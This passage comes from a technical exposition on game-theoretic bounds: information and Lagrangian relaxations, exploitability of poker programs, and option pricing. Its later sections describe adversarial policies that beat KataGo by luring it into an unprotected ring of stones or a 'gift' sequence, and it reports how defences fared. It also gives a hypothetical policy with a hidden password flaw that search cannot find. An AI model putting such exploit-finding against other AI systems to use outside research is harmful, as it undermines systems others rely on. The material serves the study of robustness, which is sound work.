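| 0.44 to 0.64 | 0.20 | 5.84 | 3.84 | top |
| above 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.84 | 3.84 | bottom |

The average is now 6.00. A still changes rows in the same scenarios as before, but gains much less from it. When B is the responder, the same guesses remove all the benefit of foresight, because the right column is best for B in every scenario. That column gives A 6.28 in state 2 and 2.28 in state 3, for an average of $0.53\times6.28+0.47\times2.28=4.40$.

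| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best responses | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Full foresight, no penalty | 4.21 | 8.56 |
| Full foresight, penalty from 8 and −8 | 4.40 | 6.00 |

Haugh and Wang report a simulated upper bound of 5.82 for the last case, with a standard error of 0.02 from 10,000 draws. That is about nine standard errors below 6.00, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. Their paper doesn't describe the simulation in enough detail to identify the cause.

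The relaxed bound depends on how the draws produce the next state, even though the true best response doesn't. If each row has its own draw and A can see both draws, the bound is 6.32. If there is only one draw and the next state also depends on B's actual column, which A can't see, the bound is 5.80. Both are valid upper bounds. The second is within sampling error of 5.82, but the paper doesn't confirm that the simulation worked the second way.

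### Why the exact value function removes the slack

If we subtract the penalties from A's total payoff and collect the terms for each state, we get

$$R-z=h(s_0)+\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r^\sigma(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]-h(s_t)\Big),$$

where $h$ is zero once the game is over. (With a finite horizon, the guess may also depend on the period.)

If the guess $h$ is exactly the value function of A's best-response problem, then by the Bellman equation no bracket can be positive, and each is zero if A plays an optimal action. The most A can get is therefore $h(s_0)=U$ in every scenario. A gains nothing from foresight, and the bound is exact, a property called strong duality.

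In the two-period game, the exact guesses 10 and −10 make the top row worth 4.4 and the bottom row worth 5.6 whatever the draw, so a single scenario is enough to find $U$. We wouldn't need a bound if we knew the exact value function, but we can expect guesses closer to it to give tighter bounds.

A useful guess only has to measure how much better one state is than another. Adding the same number to every guess for the next period doesn't change the penalty, because the average changes by the same amount. For example, guesses of 12 and −8 are both too high by 2, yet they also give exactly 5.6.

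Haugh and Wang mention several ways to choose the guesses, such as using the payoffs from playing the two fixed policies against each other. The guesses for the lower and upper bounds can differ, since A and B face different problems when they respond.

### Sampling error and looseness

In larger problems we have to estimate $U_{\text{up}}$ from a random sample of scenarios. The estimate differs from $U$ by the looseness of the bound, $U_{\text{up}}-U$, which comes from foresight that the penalty does not offset, plus the sampling error.

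With penalties computed from the guesses 8 and −8, the looseness is 0.4. The scenario totals have a standard deviation of 1.78, so 10,000 draws give a standard error of about 0.018. Four times as many draws would halve this error but would not change the looseness, which only better guesses or less foresight can reduce.

A good penalty also reduces sampling error, and exact guesses eliminate it. Without a penalty, the standard deviation is 9.03, so we would need about 26 times as many draws for the same precision.

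A loose bound is still valid, but sampling error can push the upper estimate below $U$ or even below $V$, so we should add a margin. If we raise the upper estimate and lower the lower estimate by 1.96 standard errors each, the resulting interval contains $V$ with probability at least about 95% when the sample is large.

The penalty may also need estimating, because it includes the average of $h$ over all possible next states, which may be too many to add up. A common solution is to estimate this average with a small extra simulation at each step. Brown and colleagues prove that the bound stays valid if these estimates are right on average. The bound becomes looser, though, because a responder who sees the estimated charges can pick an action whose charge happens to be too low. For example, suppose we use exact guesses in the two-period game, but the charge for each row is independently 2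 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. A's average total then rises from 5.6 to 6.3.

### Choosing what to reveal

Foresight helps only if it makes the responder's problem easy enough to solve. In the ring of 60 computers, even if A knows every random event in advance, it still has 60 possible attacks each night, or about $6\times10^{17}$ sequences over ten nights. If we can't find the best sequence, we can still bound the game's value safely by using an upper bound on that sequence's payoff. The payoff of a merely good sequence may be too low to give a valid bound.

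Brown and colleagues apply the method to a retailer who orders stock over ten periods. Demand has 19 possible levels, the cost of ordering has three, and the retailer never sees the probability distribution of demand, which changes over time. Finding an optimal policy would mean solving about $10^{12}$ optimisation problems. They consider three relaxations:

- The retailer knows all future demands and costs, so each scenario is a simple deterministic problem.
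- The retailer knows the demands and their distributions but not future costs. Each scenario is then a small random problem.
- The retailer learns only the current distribution of demand in each period. Nothing about future demand or costs is revealed, but the number of cases no longer grows exponentially with the number of periods.

If we use the same guesses for the penalties, revealing less information never loosens the bound. If some best response is known to have a simple form, we can also restrict the stronger responder to policies of that form. For example, it is never optimal to exercise a call option early except just before a dividend, so Brown and colleagues forbid early exercise at other times, even for a holder who can see the future.

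The retailer's third relaxation turns a POMDP into an MDP by revealing the hidden state, and we can do the same in a game. In the two-period game with an 80% reliable signal, revealing the second state raises A's best-response payoff from 5.31 to 5.6, so 5.6 is a valid and fairly tight upper bound.

Revealing hidden cards can be much more costly. B's policy for Kuhn's poker in the earlier example gave $U=0$. Suppose A can see B's card:

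| A's card | B's card | A's best play | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| jack | queen | bet | 0 |
| jack | king | pass, then fold | −1 |
| queen | jack | pass, then call any bet | 1.5 |
| queen | king | pass, then fold | −1 |
| king | jack | pass, then call any bet | 1.5 |
| king | queen | bet | 4/3 |

The six deals are equally likely, so $U_{\text{up}}=7/18$, or about 0.39 chips per game. The value is −1/18, so this bound is too loose to show that the game favours B.

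The bound is tighter if the responder would soon learn the hidden fact anyway. When B secretly chose to show heads either 70% or 30% of the time in matching pennies, A could work out which from B's play. Telling A the choice at the start gives it 0.4 per round, the same long-run average as the true best response.

Haugh and Wang note that games with hidden information allow considerable freedom in choosing which information the relaxation reveals, and they expect this choice to greatly affect how hard the relaxed problem is to solve.

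### When the length of the game depends on the actions

To show the responder a whole scenario, we have to know how many periods to draw. A finite horizon gives us this number. For a discounted game with an infinite horizon, *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) turns the infinite sum into a finite one by drawing a random number of periods, with $\gamma$ as the probability of continuing after each period. With $\gamma=0.99$, the average length is 100 periods. The responder's actions don't affect the length, so we can draw it in advance.

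The waste-inspection game has no discounting, and the polluter's actions affect its length, so no fixed number of draws is sure to be enough.

Haugh and Wang deal with this by drawing the states themselves from a reference rule that ignores both players' actions. From any of the 110 states where play continues, the path is equally likely to move to any other state, including the end of the game, so the average path lasts 110 nights.

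These paths occur with the wrong probabilities, so the calculation has to reweight them. Suppose the path moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, which had probability $q$ under the reference rule and would have had probability $p^\sigma(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a)$ if the responder had played $a$. The weight for that step is

$$\varphi_t(a)=\frac{p^\sigma(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a)}{q(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)}.$$

This weight multiplies all later payoffs on the path, so they count for more or less depending on whether the transition is more or less likely under $a$ than under the reference rule. This works only if the reference rule gives a positive probability to every transition that can actually happen.

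The responder now sees a fixed path and chooses an action at each step to maximise the weighted payoffs minus the penalties. We can solve this backwards along the path. Starting from zero at the end of the game, the best total from each earlier step is

$$W_t=\max_a\Big[r^\sigma(s_t,a)+\sum_{s'}p^\sigma(s'\mid s_t,a)\,h(s')+\varphi_t(a)\big(W_{t+1}-h(s_{t+1})\big)\Big].$$

If the guesses are exact, the last bracket is always zero and this becomes the Bellman equation, so $W_0=U$ on every path.

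We don't need this method to solve the two-period game, but we can use the game to check the arithmetic. Let the reference rule pick state 2 half the time, whatever A does. For the bottom row, the weights are $0.44/0.5=0.88$ for state 2 and $0.56/0.5=1.12$ for state 3. Without any penalty, the bottom row gives A $6.8+0.88\times10=15.6$ on a path to state 2 and $6.8-1.12\times10=-4.4$ on a path to state 3. The top row gives 14.4 and −5.6, so A picks the bottom row on both paths and averages exactly 5.6.

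If the reference rule instead picks state 2 with probability 0.8, the average is 6.56. The choice of reference rule therefore affects how loose the bound is, as well as the sampling error.

### The waste-inspection results

In Haugh and Wang's version of the game, the ten sites are equally spaced on a line. If the inspector picks the site where the polluter is dumping, the chance of a catch is between 0.5 and 0.95. This chance falls by 1/60 for each step the inspector moved from its previous site, and by 1/30 for each step the polluter moved from its own.

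At first, both players pick sites uniformly at random. The relaxed bounds on the polluter's expected time in business are then 128.8 and 365.5 nights. Haugh and Wang left these bounds out of their graph because they were so far apart.

Almost all of this width comes from the random policies rather than the relaxation. Against the random inspector, a polluter who alternates between the two ends of the line stays in business for 365.2 nights on average, slightly less than the relaxed upper bound. Against the random polluter, an inspector who always checks the previous night's dumping site ends the game in 128.8 nights on average, the same as the relaxed lower bound to one decimal place. The relaxed bounds are therefore very close to the exact $L$ and $U$. The upper bound also improves on the earlier estimate of 420 nights.

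Haugh and Wang then improved both policies with the Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak method, which can cycle forever in some games but worked well in this one. In each round, they used the payoffs from playing the two current policies against each other as the guesses for the penalties. The guesses improved as the policies did, and after two rounds the relaxed bounds were very tight.

Haugh and Wang could check their bounds because both of their examples were small enough to solve exactly. The examples therefore don't show how well the method works on games too large to solve. The 110-state game also has a convenient list of states from which to draw paths.

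### Game options

The larger applications to two-player games are mainly in finance. A game option, or Israeli option, is a contract that either side can end. The holder can exercise it to collect a payment $X_t$, and the issuer can cancel it by paying a larger amount $Y_t$. The holder is player A, who maximizes the expected payment, and the issuer is player B, who minimizes it. Convertible bonds are similar, since the holder can exchange the bond for shares and the issuer can call it back.

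Gärtner (2018), in *Primal-dual methods for dynamic programming equations arising in non-linear option pricing*, gives the value of such a contract as

$$V_t=\min\big\{Y_t,\;\max\{X_t,\;\mathbb{E}_t[V_{t+1}]\}\big\}.$$

The holder can always secure $X_t$ and the issuer never has to pay more than $Y_t$. If the contract's expected value in the next period lies between these limits, the contract is worth that expected value. This expectation is hard to compute if the payments depend on the prices of many assets.

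If we fix the issuer's cancellation rule, the holder faces an ordinary American option. *Pricing Israeli options* (Kühn, Kyprianou and van Schaik) proves that any cancellation rule and any penalty made of fair bets give an upper bound. To compute it, we find the exercise time on each simulated price path that gives the holder the most after the penalty, then average these amounts over all paths. Fixing the holder's exercise rule gives a lower bound in the same way. In a market where traders can reproduce any payoff, the penalty corresponds to the profits and losses of a trading strategy that hedges the contract.

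Their numerical tests use a different calculation, in which both players see the whole price path. The resulting averages are estimates, not bounds, because the errors from the two players' foresight can partly cancel out. In one test, the holder can sell a share for 100 at any time within six months, and the issuer can cancel by paying an extra 5. If the share price starts at 80, the contract is worth 20.6, and the average from 5,000 paths is 22.4 without a penalty and 20.8 with a penalty based on an ordinary put option. If it starts at 90, the contract is worth 12.4, and the penalty worsens the estimate from 12.7 to 13.2.

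Beveridge and Joshi (2011), in *Monte Carlo Bounds for Game Options Including Convertible Bonds*, also extend the bounds for American options to contracts that both parties can end, and use them to price convertible bonds. Their work partly motivated Haugh and Wang's paper on general games.

Gärtner extends the approach to a wider class of pricing equations that combine a maximum with a minimum. Under certain conditions, the solution is the value of a two-player game, and Gärtner's simulated bounds are information relaxation bounds for that game. One application is a contract in which either party may default. In *Pathwise dynamic programming*, Bender, Gärtner and Schweizer compute lower and upper bounds for this contract and two other pricing problems, one with uncertain volatility.

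The bounds can be tight even with several sources of risk. In the five-dimensional pricing tests in *A primal-dual algorithm for BSDEs* (2013), the lower and upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals typically differed by less than 1%.

More recent work trains neural networks to find good penalties. *DeepMartingale* (Ye and Wong, 2025) does this for high-dimensional stopping problems, such as American-style options, without requiring an approximate value function beforehand. *Duality and DeepMartingale for High-Dimensional Optimal Switching* (2026) extends the approach to a decision-maker who can switch repeatedly between modes of operation. Both papers study one-player problems, but a game option also becomes a one-player stopping problem once we fix one side's rule.

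Researchers have applied the method to many one-player problems outside finance. Brown and Smith review work on energy storage, inventory, exploration and reinforcement learning, but their review has no section on games.

### Relaxing limits on actions

Instead of extra information, we can give the responder extra actions. A Lagrangian relaxation removes a limit on what the responder can do and charges a price for exceeding it. Suppose A has three machines that would earn 5, 4 and 1, but can run only one at a time. The best legal choice earns 5. Now let A run any number of machines, but charge a price $\lambda$ for each one and give A back $\lambda$ for the one the rules allow:

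$$\lambda+\max(0,5-\lambda)+\max(0,4-\lambda)+\max(0,1-\lambda).$$

A player who stays within the limit incurs no net penalty, and gains $\lambda$ by running no machines, so the result is an upper bound for any $\lambda \ge 0$. The bound is 10 at $\lambda = 0$, 6 at $\lambda = 3$, and exactly 5 at $\lambda = 4$.

The main benefit is that each machine becomes a separate problem. If A has 60 machines with ten possible conditions each, the original MDP has $10^{60}$ states. If the price is fixed and the machines don't otherwise affect each other, A faces 60 MDPs with ten states each. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* explains that a Lagrangian relaxation loosens the limits on actions, while an information relaxation loosens the rule against using future information. We can also combine them by using the values of the separate problems as guesses for the penalties.

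David Brown and Haugh did this for a queue with several types of customer. Haugh and Wang warn that it might not work if an adversary controls the arrival rates. The adversary could make the rate for one type of customer depend on the queues for all the others, so the problem would no longer split into separate parts.

Approximate linear programming is another way to get an upper bound. It uses the linear program for A's best response, in which any function $h$ that satisfies all the constraints is an upper bound. If there are too many states to give each one its own variable, we can restrict $h$ to a weighted sum of a few features, such as the number of infected computers in the ring. The program then has few variables, but it still has a constraint for every state and action. If we leave some constraints out, the answer may be too low to be a valid bound.

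The same function can serve as the guess for a penalty. Each constraint requires the corresponding bracketed term in the formula for $R-z$ to be zero or negative, so if $h$ satisfies them all, the relaxed bound is at most $h(s_0)$. The relaxed bound is therefore never looser than the linear-programming bound from the same function, and it can be much tighter. In the two-period game, take $h=12$ in state 2 and −8 in state 3. The constraints then require $h$ to be at least 7.6 in state 1, while a penalty built from the same numbers gives a bound of 5.6. The penalty gives a valid bound even if $h$ violates some constraints, so we can solve the linear program with only a sample of them and use the result as a guess.

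## What an approximate best response shows

A relaxed problem gives a number that is at least $U$. A good reply found by search or machine learning can also replace the exact best response, and it gives a number that is at most $U$. This second number can't serve as an upper bound on the game's value, but it can show that a policy is bad.

### The direction of the error

Fix B's policy $\sigma$ and let A reply with any legal policy $\pi$. The best response earns at least as much, so

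$$J(\pi,\sigma)\le U.$$

The value $V$ is also at most $U$, but this doesn't tell us whether $J(\pi,\sigma)$ is above or below $V$. In the two-period game, the top row gives 4.4 against B's 0.6 mix and the bottom row gives 5.6. A reply that plays the top row with probability $y$ has an expected payoff of $5.6-1.2y$, which is above the value of 5 only if $y$ is less than a half.

A poor reply by B to A's policy causes an error in the other direction. If A plays the 0.6 mix and B replies with the left column, A gets 5.2, although B's best reply would hold A to 4.4. If we mistook the two poor replies for best responses, we would reach the contradictory conclusion that the value is at least 5.2 and at most 4.4.

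The payoff of any reply to B's policy is a lower bound on $U$. If we know $V$, subtracting it from that payoff gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, $U-V$. A reply that plays the top row one time in ten earns 5.48, so B's policy has an exploitability of at least 0.48 (the true figure is 0.6). The reply that earns 4.4 gives a lower bound of −0.6, which is useless because exploitability is never negative.

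In poker matches and many other contests, the players swap seats after every game. This makes the match symmetric, so its value is zero, and any opponent's average winnings against a program are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If we estimate those winnings by playing games, we should subtract a margin for luck.

A reply gives a lower bound on $U$, and a relaxation gives an upper bound. The 5.48 reply and the relaxed bound of 6.00 from the previous section therefore place $U$ between 5.48 and 6.00.

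### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, an approximate best response for no-limit hold'em that takes little computation. It requires the fixed policy's action probabilities, which it uses to compute the exact probability of each hand the opponent may hold. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action.

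To choose its own action, it assumes that nobody will bet again afterwards, although the opponent may fold at once. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the cost of calling and $w$ the chance of winning if both players stay in to the end. Folding counts as 0, and calling is worth $wP-(1-w)c$. If the reply raises by $a$, the opponent folds with probability $f$, and $w'$ is the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The raise is worth

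$$fP+(1-f)\big[w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\big].$$

Suppose the pot is 10, calling costs nothing and $w=0.5$, so doing nothing is worth 5. If a bet of 10 makes the opponent fold 60% of the time, mostly with weak hands, $w'$ might fall to 0.35. The bet is then worth $6+0.4\times(7-6.5)=6.2$, so the reply bets.

An approximate best response can't win more on average than an exact best response, because it plays only legal actions. The method also works on many programs that search during play, since it only needs their action probabilities in situations that come up in the test games.

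Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, all based on simplified games. They also tested Full Cards, a policy that distinguishes every hand but was computed for a game with few bet sizes and smaller stacks. The table shows how much local best response won, in thousandths of a big blind per game:

| Options for the reply | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards |
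|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also bet the pot or everything, last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 betting options, all four rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 betting options, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

In the rows marked "last two rounds only", the reply had to check or call in the first two rounds. Act1's highest figure has a margin of error of 122, so its exploitability is at least 3,180 with 97.5% confidence. The other three programs lost more. Always folding loses 750, so against a best responder all four programs lose at least four times as much as they would by folding every hand.

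A best response never does worse when it has more options, but local best response often did. It won 3,763 from Slumbot when it had to wait to bet, and only 763 when it could bet in every round. It bets too much too early because it ignores what it could learn later.

The same thing happens against a policy that always calls. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the best response is to wait for all the cards and then bet everything on any hand that is more likely than not to win. It bets on half the hands and wins three quarters of these bets, so it gains an average of 50 big blinds per game. Local best response won an average of 34 when it could bet in every round, and 49 when it waited until the third round.

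Lisý and Bowling describe Act1 as the least exploitable of the programs they tested, although Slumbot beat it in the competition. Their results show that Act1 can lose at least about 3,300 and Slumbot at least about 4,000. These lower bounds don't prove the ranking, because a better reply might win more from Act1 than from Slumbot.

The Full Cards results show more clearly that an approximate best response can lose to an exploitable policy. With only the bet sizes from the policy's own simplified game, local best response lost 536, while an exact best response with the same options won 90. With other bet sizes, local best response won 2,403.

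Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, used the method on DeepStack, a program that recomputes its policy at every decision. Local best response lost more than 350 per game to it in every setting they tried, and so gave no positive lower bound on DeepStack's exploitability. They note that this doesn't prove DeepStack is flawless. They also prove an upper bound on the exploitability of their general method, and this bound depends on the accuracy of the method's value estimates and the amount of computation. The proof doesn't cover DeepStack's restriction to a few bet sizes, which lets it play at human speed.

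### Learned best responses

Local best response relies on an assumption about later play that suits poker. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues replace this assumption with a neural network that learns the value of each situation. Fixing one policy leaves a one-player problem, so they can use reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error.

Their method, ISMCTS-BR, runs many simulations before each move. Each simulation has four steps:

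1. Draw the hidden information, such as the opponent's cards, from its exact probabilities given the fixed policy and the play so far.
2. Play forward from there. The responder picks actions that look promising or that it has rarely tried, and the fixed policy picks the opponent's actions.
3. On reaching a new situation, use the network's estimate of its value.
4. Use this estimate to update the values of the actions that led there.

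The responder then chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each action, and the network learns from the results of complete games. If the fixed policy is slow to run, the simulations can use an approximation of it. This may weaken the response, but its winnings against the real policy are still a lower bound on what a best response could win.

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method where they could compare it with exact best responses. For limit hold'em, they report the total over both seats, in thousandths of a big blind:

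| Fixed policy | Learned response | Local best response | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Random actions | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

Local best response does slightly better than the learned response against the policy that always calls, because its assumption about later play is exactly right in that case. Against a policy that acts at random, local best response finds 65% of the available value, while the learned response finds 90%.

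The learned response also earned 95% to 98% of the exact payoff against random play in Leduc hold'em and in small versions of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. It earned 96% to 99% on four small maps of the pursuit game Scotland Yard. Its weakest result was 77%, against a no-limit policy that always raises. The true percentage may be higher, because Timbers and colleagues had only an upper estimate of the exact payoff in that case.

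In full no-limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per game from a reproduction of Slumbot. Local best response had won 4,020, but against a different version of Slumbot. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, confirmed with Slumbot's author that the versions differed and tested local best response on the newer one. It won 1,388, and waiting until the third round no longer helped.

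The paper's own method won 1,774. It looks a set number of moves ahead against the fixed policy and assumes that both players play optimally after that. If its values for the later play are exact, the reply earns at least $V$, so its payoff is a valid upper bound on $V$. Errors in these values weaken the guarantee. However, exact values would already be enough to compute $V$ by looking ahead from the start.

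Looking further ahead usually helps. Against random play in Leduc, the method earned 74% as much as an exact best response when it looked one move ahead, 96% with three moves and 97% with five. But Milec and colleagues found cases where a deeper search did worse, because the reply exploited an early mistake and so missed a bigger one later.

### Trained opponents against Go programs

In Go, both players see the whole board, but there are far too many positions to compute an exact best response. Timbers and colleagues trained responders against two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself. The responders won about 20% of games against one version and 40% against the other. Training in stages, against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then 10, and so on up to the full 800, raised the win rate to around 90%.

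If the players take each colour equally often, a perfect player wins at least half the games. Win rates of 20% and 40% against AlphaZero therefore don't prove that it is exploitable. A win rate of 90% shows that AlphaZero is at least 40 percentage points from optimal, out of a possible 50.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trains an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The opponent learns only from its own moves, and when it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The opponent won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 search steps per move, and it could still beat KataGo at up to ten million steps.

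The trained opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones that it fails to protect from capture. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who since December 2022 has started a small share of its training games from positions that contain the ring attack. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's usual kind of neural network with a vision transformer, an architecture from image recognition, in case the usual kind caused the weakness.

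Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents against each defended program:

| Defence | Attack | Program's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
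| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker that won 81% of its games took less than 5% as much computation to train as its target.

A program with more search is a different policy, so each result applies only to the amount of search used in that test. The 42% result is below half, so it doesn't prove a minimum, but it is still a bad sign for a program this strong because the attacker relies on the same crude trick.

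The defences worked against the attacks they were trained on. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of games to the earlier attackers. The attacker that won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps won 4% when it used 4,096, and another new attacker also failed when the defender searched more. Someone who had tried only those two attackers might have concluded that more search made the defender safe.

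The nine rounds resemble double oracle with learned responses instead of exact ones, so they can't rule out further improvement. Training the attackers also took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to train many different attackers with less computation, or using methods that extend double oracle with learned responses.

### When a search finds nothing

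Any reply we find gives only a lower bound on $U$, so a search that finds no good reply leaves $U$ unknown. For an extreme example, suppose the players repeat matching pennies for 1,000 rounds. B tosses a fair coin every round, unless A's first 40 choices match a secret sequence of heads and tails. If they do, B shows heads for the rest of the game, and A can win the last 960 rounds.

There are $2^{40}$ possible sequences, or about a trillion, so a learner that tries a million of them has less than one chance in a million of finding the right one. Every wrong sequence earns zero on average, so the payoffs don't guide the search. Judged by the learner's result, B's policy would almost certainly look perfect.

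An exact calculation reveals the flaw. B's memory needs only 42 settings: one for each number of correct choices from 0 to 39, one for a completed password and one for a failed attempt. Once we add this memory to the state, dynamic programming gives a best response that earns 960.

Real policies are unlikely to contain passwords, but exploiting KataGo's weakness also required moves that a strong player would have no reason to try. Using several kinds of search reduces the risk of missing such flaws. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied game situations that a policy handles badly instead of training an opponent. This is faster, but a mistake in one of these situations makes the policy more exploitable only if an opponent can bring the situation about.

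### Testing the search on smaller games

We can judge how much a search is likely to miss by trying it on games where we know the exact answer. It is important to test it against several kinds of policy, because it may find much more of the available winnings against one than against another. In limit hold'em, local best response found 99% of the available winnings against a policy that always calls, but only 65% against one that acts at random.

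Weak policies are also easier to exploit than good ones. Milec and colleagues tested replies to Leduc policies from the early rounds of CFR, the method of repeated play behind Cepheus. After 34 rounds, the policy was still exploitable, but local best response could no longer win anything from it. Percentages become less reliable as a policy approaches optimal play, because a small error in the reply's winnings is then a large share of the total.

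The time a learner needs to exploit a policy is also informative. Timbers and colleagues compared a Leduc policy that always folds with one produced by seven iterations of CFR⁺. The two policies' exact exploitabilities were almost the same, 1 and 1.01, but the learner took longer to exploit the CFR⁺ policy. An opponent with limited time to learn would therefore find that policy harder to beat.

Researchers still use small games for this reason. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) chose Leduc for *StratFormer* because they could compute exact best responses there. Their program learns an opponent's habits during play and tries to exploit them. It won 0.84 big blinds per hand against a very aggressive policy with an exploitability of 1.26, but only 0.02 against a policy that calls too often and has an exploitability of 0.53. Without the exact exploitability, we might have thought the second policy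 was nearly optimal.

A method that found 95% of the available winnings in every small game might still miss a much larger share in a big one, so dividing its result by 0.95 only estimates exploitability and doesn't give an upper bound. For games where exact best responses are out of reach, Li and Huang point to statistical estimates of a program's performance that remain valid no matter when testing stops. These estimates account for luck in the games played, but not for what a stronger opponent might have won.
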